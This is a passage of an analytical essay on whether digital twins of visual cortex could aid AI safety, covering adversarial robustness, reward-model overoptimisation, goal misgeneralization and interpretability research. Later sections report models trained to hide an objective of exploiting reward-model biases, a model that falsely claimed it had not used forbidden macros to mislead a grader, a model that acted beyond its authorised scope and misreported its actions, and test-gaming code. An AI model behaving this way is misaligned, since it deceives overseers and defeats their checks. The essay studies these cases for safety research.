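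Chen and Macosko compare this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its reward function gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, and all its strategy follows from that. If someone swapped the two numbers and left the learning procedure unchanged, the program would become very good at getting itself checkmated. Nobody could tell from a complete description of the learning procedure whether the program had been trained to win or to lose.

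The Thousand Brains team seem comfortable with this conclusion. Their system, Monty, learns models of objects such as cups and bowls by moving small sensors over them, then uses those models to recognise the objects and plan where to move its sensors next. When the scholar on the forum asked about ethics, a member of the team said that a later version should be able to learn models of ethics and religion too, but that people would decide what to do with them. She added that asking about the ethics of such a system was like asking whether a map has ethics. She meant this as reassurance, but it is also very close to the objector's point, because on her account the general cortical algorithm models the world and something else chooses the goals.

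Hawkins says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group would not look for special circuits for understanding other humans, because the cortex models people in the same way as it models everything else. That could be true, but the method alone won't explain what people want to do with their understanding. A confidence trickster and a nurse may both understand a lonely pensioner very well, though only the nurse wants to help him.

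Marblestone's views have changed in a way that fits this argument. In 2014 he was looking for diversity in the cortical circuits themselves. In 2016, he writes in Asterisk, he proposed that evolution had built many specific cost functions, which might train different parts of the cortex to learn different things. Under that proposal, much of the diversity is in $q_a$, and the circuits can be largely alike.

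The learning rule still matters to what an animal wants. The two circuits in the juice example received identical rewards but came to expect different amounts. An animal that averaged all its past results might keep seeking a source of food long after it had run out, while one that relied on recent results would soon give up. To predict either animal's goals, researchers would need to know both the rule and the rewards. If the cortex is uniform, they might learn the rule from visual cortex, which would help them understand motivation. However, they would need more than a twin to do so, and they would still have to find the rewards elsewhere.

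So a defender of twins can't gain much by insisting that cortical areas are uniform. If they are, what researchers learn in V1 is more likely to apply to the areas that evaluate and plan, but the circuits also have less to do with why animals want different things.

### What could still carry over

The reply is stronger when it concerns particular mechanisms that many areas share. Marcus and colleagues, who are critics of uniformity, drew up a preliminary list of the operations that different parts of the cortex might perform. They assign working memory and decision-making to the prefrontal cortex, the latter with help from the basal ganglia. But the list also includes gain control, which adjusts how strongly neurons respond, and routing, which controls where information goes next. Marcus and colleagues describe both as common across many cortical areas, so visual cortex is a sensible place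 to study them.

One well-known form of gain control is divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the input of its neighbours. In a simple version, a neuron with input $I_i$ responds with

$$r_i = \frac{I_i}{1 + \sum_j I_j}$$

where the sum includes the neuron itself. A set of vertical stripes that provides an input of 4 produces a response of 4/5, or 0.8. Add horizontal stripes that give a second neuron an input of 5, and the first neuron's response falls to 4/10, or 0.4, although the vertical stripes haven't changed.

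The orbitofrontal cortex compares the values of different goods, and Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons there that respond to a good in the same way whatever the alternative is. The simplest prediction from vision is that a neuron that responds to grape juice will become less active when the experimenter adds an attractive alternative, which is wrong for these neurons. Normalization may still operate there in some other form, perhaps relative to the range of rewards that the monkey has come to expect. The formula from visual cortex gives researchers a precise hypothesis about value, but they have to record from the orbitofrontal cortex to test it.

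Context and feedback may be more promising, because they affect what an animal does with what it sees. A twin of the postrhinal cortex with hunger as an input could show whether hunger multiplies the response to food cues, adds to it or changes which features the neurons respond to. If researchers found that hunger had the same effect in the orbitofrontal cortex, they would have learned something general about how needs influence perception and choice. Tolias is particularly interested in connections that carry signals backwards or sideways, which many AI networks lack. He suggested to MIT Technology Review that the brain has these connections for a reason.

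Mineault and colleagues suggest a practical way to make use of whatever the areas share. Researchers could take a core that they have trained on a lower visual area and use it as the starting point for a twin of a higher one. The roadmap also gives a formula for how accurate a twin can be when its core is fixed:

$$\text{accuracy} = R^2\,\sigma(a \log t + b \log R^2 + c)$$

Accuracy is the share of the neurons' predictable activity that the twin explains, and $t$ is the recording time. $R^2$ is the share the core could explain with unlimited data, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants researchers fit to the data. If a borrowed core has an $R^2$ of 0.3, the twin will never explain more than 30% of that activity, however long the recording. A twin with a poor core also learns more slowly.

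Suppose researchers froze a core from V1 and used it to predict orbitofrontal neurons while a monkey chose between pictures that stood for different juices. The core would produce the same features for a picture whether or not the monkey was thirsty, but the neurons' responses would change, so the twin's accuracy would probably soon level off at a low value. Researchers could improve the twin by adding thirst as an input and continuing to train the core. If it then needed much less data than a twin trained from scratch, the V1 core would have proved useful, though not necessarily because the two areas contain the same circuit. The researchers would also have to test a core from an ordinary image-recognition network, like those in the macaque twins, to see whether a core trained without brain data worked just as well.

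## Whether robust perception makes AI systems safer

A defender of twins can concede that they reveal little about motivation and still think they are worth building, because they might help engineers make AI systems that are harder to fool. This reply assumes that robust perception makes AI systems safer and that twins are a good way to achieve it. The evidence for the first assumption is considerably better than for the second.

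### Why brittle perception is dangerous

A very simple classifier shows how faint noise can turn a chihuahua into a microwave. Suppose it multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i$$

Suppose a simple image classifier multiplies each of a photograph's 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "microwave". Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a dog scores 0.5. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, making it darker where the weight is positive and lighter where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1. The score becomes −0.5 and the classifier answers "microwave", although a person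 would probably see no difference. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

Mineault and colleagues discuss the weakness in terms of features. Some features of a picture, perhaps the outline of an ear, still indicate a dog after a slight change to the pixels. Others, perhaps a faint texture, work just as well on ordinary photographs but fail after such a change. Fragile features greatly outnumber robust ones, and standard training rewards accuracy on ordinary photographs, so networks tend to use the fragile ones too.

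Attackers can fool a network without access to its inner workings by submitting slightly altered images and seeing how its answers change. According to The Transmitter, language models have the same weakness, and larger datasets and more computing power don't remove it. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues reported that the most robust networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, still did worse than people, even though training them took about as much computing power as training the language model GPT-3.5.

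Perception can also fail without an attack. The roadmap gives the example of a self-driving car that reaches a broken traffic light in a snowstorm just as a child runs into the street. Engineers can't collect training data for every such combination. People cope better with unfamiliar situations, partly because they recognise familiar parts in new arrangements. For example, someone who had never seen a pink elephant would still know what it was.

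These dangers exist even when a system has exactly the goals its designers intended. They therefore count against the broad reading of premise 4, on which goals and values are the core of all AI safety. An objector could answer that such accidents are limited in scale, whereas a highly capable system with the wrong goals could do far more damage. That may be true, but it is a judgement about which risks matter most, and it doesn't make the smaller risks unimportant.

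### Errors in reward models

Perception is more closely connected to values when one network evaluates another's output. Developers often train language models this way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model must recognise what an answer contains to score it properly. If it can't distinguish an invented reference from a real one, it may reward the invention. Even a few such errors can do harm, because training leads the language model to them more often than chance would. Training searches for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. A longer search finds more of these errors, much as an attacker finds the noise that fools a vision network, although nobody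 in training intends to fool the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

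In the simplest method, called best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then follows the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit of choosing by proxy score, and $\beta$ reflects the damage from relying on that score too heavily. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 150 and falls to 0.75 when $n$ is about 22,000, so the extra searching makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on new results with up to 60,000.

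Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. More surprisingly, a larger language model didn't exploit the errors any faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original answers whether the model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

Simple random error can't account for the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, and the share of the apparent improvement that is real is

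$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true scores do, half of the improvement is real. With noise of this kind, the true score would never go down. The gold score did go down, so the proxies must have made errors of a different kind, perhaps large ones on unusual answers. That would make them rather like vision networks that do well on ordinary photographs but fail on doctored ones.

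Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, investigated how much additional feedback would help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified version of the problem:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

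Here, $\sigma$ is how much the answers vary in true quality, $K$ is how far the optimised model may move from the original, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the other quantity, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

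Because of the logarithm, feedback is an inefficient remedy. If $\sigma$ is 1, $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is large enough, 300,000 comparisons give a limit of about 4.2. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to about 4.7, an improvement of only 12%. Curves of this general shape fit the measured scores with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%.

The best reason to think that robust perception has something to do with values is that better representations might let a reward model learn more from each comparison. The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that the quality of one answer carries no information about the quality of another. But real reward models generalise between similar answers, and how well they do so depends on which answers they represent as similar. A network that grouped things as people do could presumably learn people's preferences from fewer examples.

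Safety is a weaker reason to build sensory twins. Chatbots' reward models read text, and a model of how V1 responds to stripes won't help them recognise an invented reference. Twins are more relevant to robots. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot with a reward model that scores photographs of a kitchen. The robot might learn to arrange crumbs so that the reward model mistakes them for part of the worktop's pattern, although a person would notice them at once. A reward model with more human-like vision would detect them too. But if the robot swept the crumbs under the fridge, even perfect vision wouldn't help, because they wouldn't appear in the photograph.

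A reward model can also recognise everything correctly and still reward the wrong things. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Overoptimisation occurred with these methods too, and one of the formulas from Gao and colleagues fit it well. The less capable models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Any network can distinguish a long answer from a short one, so more robust perception of length would not correct the mistake of treating length as a sign of quality.

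Both experiments with gold models measured how well a proxy copied a judge. A perfect copy would inherit the judge's faults, which in people include a preference for flattery that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game. Their agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

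This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. To see why better perception might not prevent it, let $c$ be 1 for a place with a coin and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 for a place beside the end wall and 0 otherwise. An agent gives each place the value

$$u = w_c\,c + w_b\,b$$

In training, the coin is always beside the wall, so $c$ and $b$ are both 1 there. An agent with $w_c = 10$ and $w_b = 0$ predicts the reward perfectly, and so does an agent with $w_c = 0$ and $w_b = 10$. When the coin moves, the first agent follows it and the second goes to the wall. Both agents can tell a coin from a wall without error, but they pursue different things because their weights differ, as with the two animals that shared a twin. The training levels fit either set of weights.

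The real agent's behaviour doesn't prove that it recognised the coin, since it had never needed to distinguish the coin from its surroundings. Clearer vision might have given it a separate representation of the coin, but would not have given it a reason to stop at the coin.

Langosco and colleagues made the failure less common by sometimes placing the coin elsewhere during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another solution, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information. Such an agent would have to notice that coins and end walls no longer went together before it could reconsider its goal, so this kind of solution may well require good perception.

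Robust perception can also make an AI system more dangerous if its goals are bad, because it helps the system achieve them. If a military drone has mistakenly selected a wedding party as its target, the guests are safer if a patterned cloth can confuse it. Brittle perception is still a hazard in a system with good goals. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but robust vision is useful for almost any goal.

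In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Better perception could have helped if the model had misread its instructions, which the published accounts don't rule out. But recognising objects more reliably would do little to make a model ask before acting or report its actions truthfully. OpenAI tested for this kind of problem more directly in work described in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the previous version. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their authority. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards,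 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Whether brain data makes networks robust

Even where robust perception would make a system safer, twins are only one of several ways to achieve it. Several groups have used recordings from animals to make image classifiers more robust, usually by training a network to label pictures while organising its internal activity more like the brain's. In one of the studies that Mineault and colleagues review, responses from 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 improved a network's accuracy on noisy pictures by 22.5%. In another, responses from 188 neurons in a late stage of macaque visual cortex improved accuracy under several mild attacks by about 10% to 21%.

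These are large gains, but most of the studies compared their networks with ones that had no special protection. Engineers already have a better defence, called adversarial training, in which they generate misleading examples and train the network to classify them correctly. A method based on brain data would have to outperform adversarial training or add something to it.

Mineault and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation, with a robust artificial network in place of the brain. They produced this "teacher" by adversarial training on MNIST-1D, a collection of short computer-generated signals that a network sorts into ten classes. They then trained "student" networks to copy it. Some students learned only the teacher's labels, while others also learned to match its representations. For the second group, the researchers measured how similar the teacher's internal activity was for each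 pair of examples, and trained the student to show the same pattern of similarities. They used only clean examples for matching, meaning ones that nobody had altered to mislead a network.

The researchers then attacked the students, changing each value in a signal by up to 0.16. On the smallest training set, students with ordinary training were right 45% of the time. Matching the teacher's representations raised this to 62%, and adversarial training raised it to 68%. Matching therefore gave about three-quarters of the benefit of adversarial training, although these students had never seen a misleading example. But combining the two methods gave at most about 1 percentage point more than adversarial training alone.

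A one-point gain in robustness may be worth having, since Mineault and colleagues estimate that engineers would otherwise need about twice as much computing power to achieve it, if published trends for adversarial training hold. However, conditions in the simulation were much more favorable than they would be in real neuroscience, because the researchers could observe the teacher's activity perfectly and generate as much data as they liked. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 photographs and added noise to the activity, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

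Recordings from real neurons are noisy, but a good twin predicts a neuron's typical response to a picture. Researchers could use those predictions instead of the raw recordings to train a network. This could preserve a benefit that the noise would otherwise hide, though it couldn't make the benefit larger than it would be with perfect recordings.

The simulation may have underestimated what networks could learn from the brain. The teacher had acquired its robustness through adversarial training, so its students could gain little from it that they couldn't get from that training directly. Brains evolved under different pressures and may use strategies that engineers have not found. Mineault and colleagues call the direct path from neural data to robust networks narrow, but they think that understanding how the brain forms robust representations could inspire new algorithms. This hope is reasonable,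 but it supports studying robustness in brains, and twins would have to help explain the brain's methods as well as predict its responses.

A twin also might not share the robustness of the brain it models. Researchers usually train twins on ordinary pictures or films, so a twin might predict a neuron's response to a photograph of a chihuahua very well but fail badly when someone adds noise designed to fool it, even if the neuron's own response hardly changes. Mineault and colleagues knew of no one, when they wrote the roadmap in 2024, who had trained a network only to imitate neural data on a large scale and then tested it against attacks.

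One proposal is to show animals misleading images while recording from their neurons, train digital twins on the recordings, and compare those twins with the best existing defences against such images. If the noise that fools an artificial network barely affected responses in V1, a twin of V1 could help explain why. But if the noise disrupted V1 and later areas corrected the error, researchers would need twins of those later areas to find out how.

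## Whether interpretability learned on visual cortex carries over to goals

Digital twins of sensory cortex might also help with interpretability, which could make AI safer even if the twins did nothing for robustness. Testers who only watch how a system behaves will miss any problem they don't think to test for. If they could also read its internal workings, they might discover that it is deceiving them, or find and change the part responsible for a fault. Mineault and colleagues give both as reasons for studying the internals of AI systems.

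The argument for using twins is that they are as open to inspection as any artificial network but also make predictions about real neurons. Researchers could develop methods for explaining networks on twins, check the explanations against a living brain, and then apply the methods to AI systems. To help with alignment, the methods would eventually have to reveal what an AI system is trying to achieve. Two studies from May 2026 show what researchers can currently learn from a twin.

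### Describing neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used twins to describe in plain English what 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 respond to. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and picked the 15 that should excite each neuron most. If a neuron was active enough at rest for a drop to be informative, they also picked the 15 that should suppress it most. Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, then summarised what the captions in each set had in common. One V4 neuron, for instance, seemed to prefer high-contrast shapes that looked like eyes.

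To test the descriptions, the researchers had Gemini turn them into prompts for an image generator. They rotated, resized and shifted the images to suit each neuron, then ran them through the twin. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the twin predicted a higher response to the best image than to 95% of the photographs. For 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested, images based on the descriptions of what suppresses a neuron produced a lower predicted response than 95% of the photographs. When the researchers adjusted random photographs in the same way, only 8.8% of neurons passed the first test and 13.3% passed the second.

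In V1, the descriptions of what excites a neuron also worked for 96.1% of neurons, but the descriptions of what suppresses it worked for only 56.6%, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. Lad and colleagues suggest that too many different things may suppress a V1 neuron for one description to cover. The exact angle and width of a stripe may also be hard to specify in words.

The test is less demanding than it sounds. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000, whereas each description came from the top 15. An image can also pass when the description is wrong about what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds only to a bright spot on a dark background, the description "an animal's eye surrounded by fur" might still produce images that excite it.

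More importantly for the argument about checking explanations against a brain, Lad and colleagues ran all these tests on the twins and never showed the new images to a monkey. They restricted the study to neurons that the twins predicted well, which excluded about half of those recorded in V4. They point out that similar twins have made predictions that held up in living animals, but they call a direct test in animals an essential next step.

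Such a test would be especially useful for V4, because the researchers took that twin's core from an image-recognition network and left it unchanged. The core, Gemini and the image generator had all learned from similar photographs, so they might emphasize the same features, even ones that have less effect on the monkey's neurons. The comparison with random photographs shows that this can't explain the whole result, but not that the descriptions would hold for very different images.

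The method passed one check against biology when it rediscovered that V1 neurons respond to edges and stripes, although nobody had built this knowledge into it. It found no fundamentally new kind of response in either area, but a method should get known cases right before anyone trusts it on unknown ones.

### Twins that predict alike but differ inside

An explanation of a twin's predictions may leave out how the twin produces them. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of eight twins of mouse V1. They trained all eight on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, but gave each a different network design for processing video frames. They then froze the twins and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a particular fact can be read from a network's internal activity. The probes were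 trained to identify the angle of stripes, detect a briefly flashed target and determine which way a cloud of dots was moving.

Twins that predicted the neurons better also tended to contain more readable information about the stripes and the target. Across the eight designs, the correlation was 0.79 for the stripes and 0.88 for the target. The correlation for motion was 0.69, which was not quite statistically significant, and most of the twins' motion scores were close to chance.

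Lima and colleagues also measured how widely each twin's activity was spread across independent patterns. If $\lambda_k$ is the amount of variation in the $k$-th strongest pattern, then roughly

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the 200th pattern has a tenth as much variation as the 20th, and when $\alpha$ is 2, it has a hundredth as much. Earlier recordings from mouse V1 gave values close to 1. The twins' values were generally higher, but the twins that predicted better had values closer to the mouse's.

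However, two twins with almost the same prediction score, about 0.53, differed internally. They detected the target equally well, but a probe could identify the angle of the stripes 78% of the time from one and only 61% of the time from the other (guessing would give 12.5%). The comparison covers only eight designs from one family, but it is enough to show that matching the neurons doesn't determine what a twin represents internally.

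Each of a twin's outputs corresponds to a recorded neuron, so an experimenter can test a description of that output in the animal. A unit in the middle of the network has no recorded neuron to test against. Researchers looking for an AI system's goals need to explain its internal activity, and recordings constrain that part of a twin least, which weakens the case for a biological check.

Another weakness of probes is that they can accurately read information from a network that doesn't use it, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes. Finding out whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as changing the relevant activity and seeing whether the output changes.

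### From features to objectives

Researchers could describe perfectly what a unit responds to and still not know what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose a chatbot keeps adding chocolate to recipes, and researchers find a unit that becomes active whenever chocolate comes up. That finding wouldn't show whether the chatbot adds chocolate because it expects users to enjoy it or because it expects a reward model to give the recipe a higher score.

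The researchers could distinguish these objectives by telling the chatbot that the reward model now penalises chocolate but the user still loves it. A chatbot whose objective was a high score would leave the chocolate out, and one whose objective was to please the user would keep it in. The chocolate unit might respond identically to the word "chocolate" in both chatbots.

Finding an objective therefore involves identifying an outcome that the system represents and showing that its choices depend on that outcome. Lad and colleagues' method could help with the first part if some unit represented the outcome, but not with the second, because their twins don't choose anything.

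### Searching language models for hidden objectives

The chocolate example comes from a real experiment. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a secret aim, to test whether other people would find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

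*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model detected its objective. Detecting a model's objective is much closer to what alignment needs than describing a V4 neuron. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, where an investigator could find the documents about the invented study.

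The researchers wanted to know whether an investigator could succeed without that data. One established tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into a few features from a long list. When AI agents investigated the model with this tool, they found features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but they didn't discover that the biases were all ways of exploiting known errors in reward models.

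Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a tool they call a natural language autoencoder. One network turns an activation $h$ into a short English description, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. The trained versions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The principle is similar to the test that Lad and colleagues used, in which a good description of a neuron had to produce images that would excite it.

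Agents with this tool found the hidden objective more often than agents without it, and could find it even without access to the training data. Typically, an agent would get the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then find a description that attributed the choice to known biases in reward models. The tool mainly helped agents connect a bias to the aim behind it, and didn't help them find significantly more of the biases.

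The same kind of tool has been useful on a model that nobody had deliberately corrupted. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code) in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the descriptions of its activations suggested it had added the line to mislead one.

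Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions often include false details about the text the model is reading, although the general themes are more reliable. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

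In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the more basic objection that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents.

Šekrst and Geld apply this objection to an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a background instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activity, the model gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the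 description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added activity may have worked like a new instruction. The model would then have changed its answer whether the original activation was a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a particular output.

Objectives recently given to a model may be easier to recover. *PRISM* (2026) presents a method for reading a model's current instructions, prohibitions and subgoals from its activations. The method recovered substantially more of them than earlier methods did, and it could help people monitor whether a model is following its instructions. But training could have given the model an unwanted goal that appears in none of its instructions.

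### How much looking inside helps

Sheshadri and colleagues compared interpretability tools with ordinary questioning on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, and didn't look inside the model.

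Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. On models with the strongest training against confessing, tools that read or changed internal activity lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to particular tests. The sparse autoencoder revealed relevant features, related to the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

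Interpretability did help in some cases. With conversation alone, agents discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but varied prompts raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. Many of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than goals, so success in finding them is only indirect evidence about finding goals.

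### Why go through the cortex?

Researchers can already examine the internals of language models and test explanations on them directly. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers suppressed an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Neuroscientists can rarely edit a brain so precisely. Developing such methods on twins first is justified only if something about the brain makes up for the extra work.

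One method that might carry over is the biological check, which could show whether an explanation of a model holds for the system it imitates. AI researchers face the same question when they study a simplified copy of a language model, as in the Dallas experiment, but they can check the original model directly and don't need an animal experiment. Decades of research on V1 also provide known answers for testing interpretability methods, but those answers are about edges and stripes. Marks and colleagues' model is a more relevant test because it provides a known answer about an objective, even if that objective is artificial.

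The better reason is that neuroscience and AI interpretability share many tools. Mineault and colleagues describe how AI researchers found curve-detecting units in an image-recognition network. The researchers looked for the images that excited each unit most, then measured its responses to curves at different angles, much as neuroscientists had long done with visual neurons. Sparse autoencoders also closely resemble sparse coding, an idea neuroscientists have used to explain why V1 neurons respond to edges. This is good evidence that ideas from the study of vision can carry over to AI. But both examples are methods for finding features, and sparse autoencoders gave little help in finding the hidden objective.

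Those ideas also came from visual neuroscience in general and did not depend on twins. Much of the recent borrowing has been by neuroscience from AI research. Lad and colleagues adapted automatic methods for labelling units that AI researchers had already used on artificial networks, and Lima and colleagues used linear probes, which are standard in AI research. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents repeatedly propose, test and revise explanations of features in language models. This produced better explanations than a single attempt and did not require a twin. Lad and colleagues made only one attempt per description and see repeated revision as a next step.

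Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI interpretability may already have incorporated many of neuroscience's insights. They think bringing its tools back to neuroscience, particularly to twins, is promising and underexplored. Doing so could be very good for neuroscience, but it isn't evidence that twins will help anyone find an AI system's goals.

Neither of the 2026 twin studies tried its methods on a system with goals. Researchers could test the case for twins by developing an interpretability method on them and then using it on the models that Sheshadri and colleagues released. If it found more hidden behaviours than a method developed with similar effort directly on language models, the work on visual cortex would have given AI researchers something they could not easily have got themselves.

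## Whether sensory work has to come first

Someone can agree that today's twins reveal little about goals and still want to build them, because later models of motivation may depend on them. Defenders of twins can call sensory work a first step, like teaching a child the letter B, which is of little use on its own but is needed for reading. But "first step" can mean several things, and each would justify a very different amount of spending.

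Some first steps are logically required. Nobody can know that a family spends more than it earns without knowing something about its earnings. Others are technically required. The goal makes sense without them, but there is no other practical way to reach it. For example, astronomers could not have photographed the far side of the Moon without rockets. Still others are only the easiest place to start. Many people learn to drive in an empty car park, although they could have learnt on a quiet road.

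People who care about motivation have to fund sensory twins if understanding motivation requires them, whether logically or technically. If twins are only the easiest place to start, those people also have to ask how much of the work will carry over to motivation and whether it is worth the wait.

### Learning about drives without a model of vision

One clear case of someone learning about a motivation without a model of visual cortex is enough to refute the claim that sensory work logically has to come first. Liu and colleagues' study of isolated mice is such a case. Without modelling how one mouse sees another, they found and controlled neurons that make a mouse seek company. Asterisk also mentions a Caltech laboratory that found a hypothalamic circuit combining an animal's drive state with social contact to control mating, and other researchers who found circuits for laughter by tickling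 rats.

Many drives need visual information, since a mouse has to notice a hawk before it can flee. But in Byrnes's theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem receive visual information separately from the cortex, through the superior colliculus in the midbrain. Asterisk describes the colliculus as a mostly innate visual system that can react before the cortex has finished processing a scene, or before a young animal's cortex has learned what a face is. Its signals can trigger innate behaviour directly and contribute to the rewards that train the rest of the brain.

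A model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012 illustrates how simple visual signals could do such training. It starts with a built-in cue for one object making another move, and labels whatever caused the movement as a hand. Once it recognises hands, it can learn to tell where people are looking, because eyes tend to turn towards hands, though it also needs a built-in face detector to find the eyes. Scientists don't have to study a brain in the order it develops, but the example shows that they can describe a teaching signal without a finished account of everything it teaches.

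Drives still depend partly on the cortex, since the colliculus could not recognise an insult about politics. But the colliculus is also a sensory structure, and researchers could build a digital twin of it. Anyone who wants to model vision because drives depend on it has a better reason to start with the colliculus than with V1.

Some questions about motivation need a model of visual cortex for a full answer. To predict which of two unfamiliar pictures an animal will walk towards, a researcher needs to know both how its visual areas respond and what value it attaches to those responses. But the researcher can study either first. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, for example, measured what grape juice was worth to a monkey without a model of how the monkey saw the offer.

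### What the recording estimates show

The technical claim is more plausible. Researchers may need good models of the areas that supply information before they can build good models of the areas that use it to evaluate and plan. The best evidence comes from estimates of how much recording a twin needs.

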